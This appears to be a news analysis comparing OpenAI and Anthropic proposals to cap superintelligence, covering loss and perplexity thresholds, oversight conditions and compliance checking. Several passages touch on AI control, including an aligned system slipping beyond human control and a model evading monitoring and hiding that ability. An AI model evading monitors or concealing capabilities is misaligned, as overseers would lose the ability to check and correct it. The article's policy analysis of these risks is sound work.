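On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose a limit on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. The limit would change as the industry became more confident in its safety, security and alignment techniques. Their second principle would require companies to demonstrate safeguards that match a model's abilities each time it crosses a capability threshold.

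The second principle resembles the companies' existing safety frameworks, except that the standards would be shared. Altman and Brockman argue that common standards would keep more careful companies from falling behind. Such standards would address a developer's concern that it would lose ground by pausing alone, provided its main rivals also adopted them.

Altman and Brockman's first principle rests on a newer concern, that even a fully aligned AI could escape people's control if it were far beyond human understanding. For example, an aligned system might give good advice that nobody could check, and people might gradually stop deciding anything for themselves. Better monitoring alone would not remove that concern. Most other proposals for a limit assume that developers can lift it once they know a model is aligned.

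This condition is also harder to measure. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI suggests perplexity as a possible basis for capability thresholds, but a loss of 0.70 on OpenAI's code does not measure how far a model is ahead of people. A company would need tests that give humans and models the same tasks, and these become less useful once models do better than any person on all of them. The condition is also looser than Pachocki's, because an industry can become more confident without reaching any particular milestone.

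### Where the companies agree

| Part of the limit | Pachocki | Altman and Brockman | Kaplan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Loss and other measurements | Perplexity as one possibility | Loss, overall capability after training, ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research |
| Level | A first limit, with no figure | A changing limit relative to people | No common figure |
| Condition | A concrete monitoring milestone | Growing confidence, and safeguards to match each threshold | Enough human oversight, with no agreed milestone |
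| Checker | None named in November | None named | Evaluators working inside the companies |

The two companies agree most closely on what to measure. Both would track pretraining loss alongside other measures, and oaoage reports that Anthropic intends to share data with OpenAI and others. Ajeya Cotra of METR has also called perplexity a natural metric for such limits. Using several measures, however, requires a rule for combining them. Suppose the limits were a loss of 0.88 and an index score of 145. GPT-4.5 would have crossed only the first and o3 only the second. If crossing either limit were enough to require a stop, a company would have had to stop both models. If a model had to cross both limits, the company could have trained either one.

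Kaplan's additional measures are more closely related to the dangers he worries about, but some would be hard to use. Anthropic's own threshold for AI research has been hard to use too. A model's ability to evade monitoring is even harder to test, because a model with that ability might be able to hide it.

They agree in general terms on the condition, which is that people's ability to oversee AI should keep up with what it can do, but they have not agreed on a test for whether it is met. The level is the least settled part. Pachocki has named a range to worry about, but only on OpenAI's private scale, and the companies would need a common scale before they could debate a common number.

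They also have not settled who would check compliance. The Rupture Brief notes that OpenAI's two November essays mention no outside verifier, so each company would in effect check itself. This may understate what OpenAI would accept, because in September Pachocki wanted auditors, government agencies or international bodies to enforce shared safety requirements. The planned standards authority could do some of the checking, and a law could give a checker the power to make a company stop.

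A limit on training is harder to check than a limit on release. An outside institute can test a finished model that a company submits, but it cannot find a model the company has kept to itself or tell that a training run will soon cross the limit. Kaplan's embedded evaluators could do both if companies let them see every large training run, including runs for models that customers will never use.
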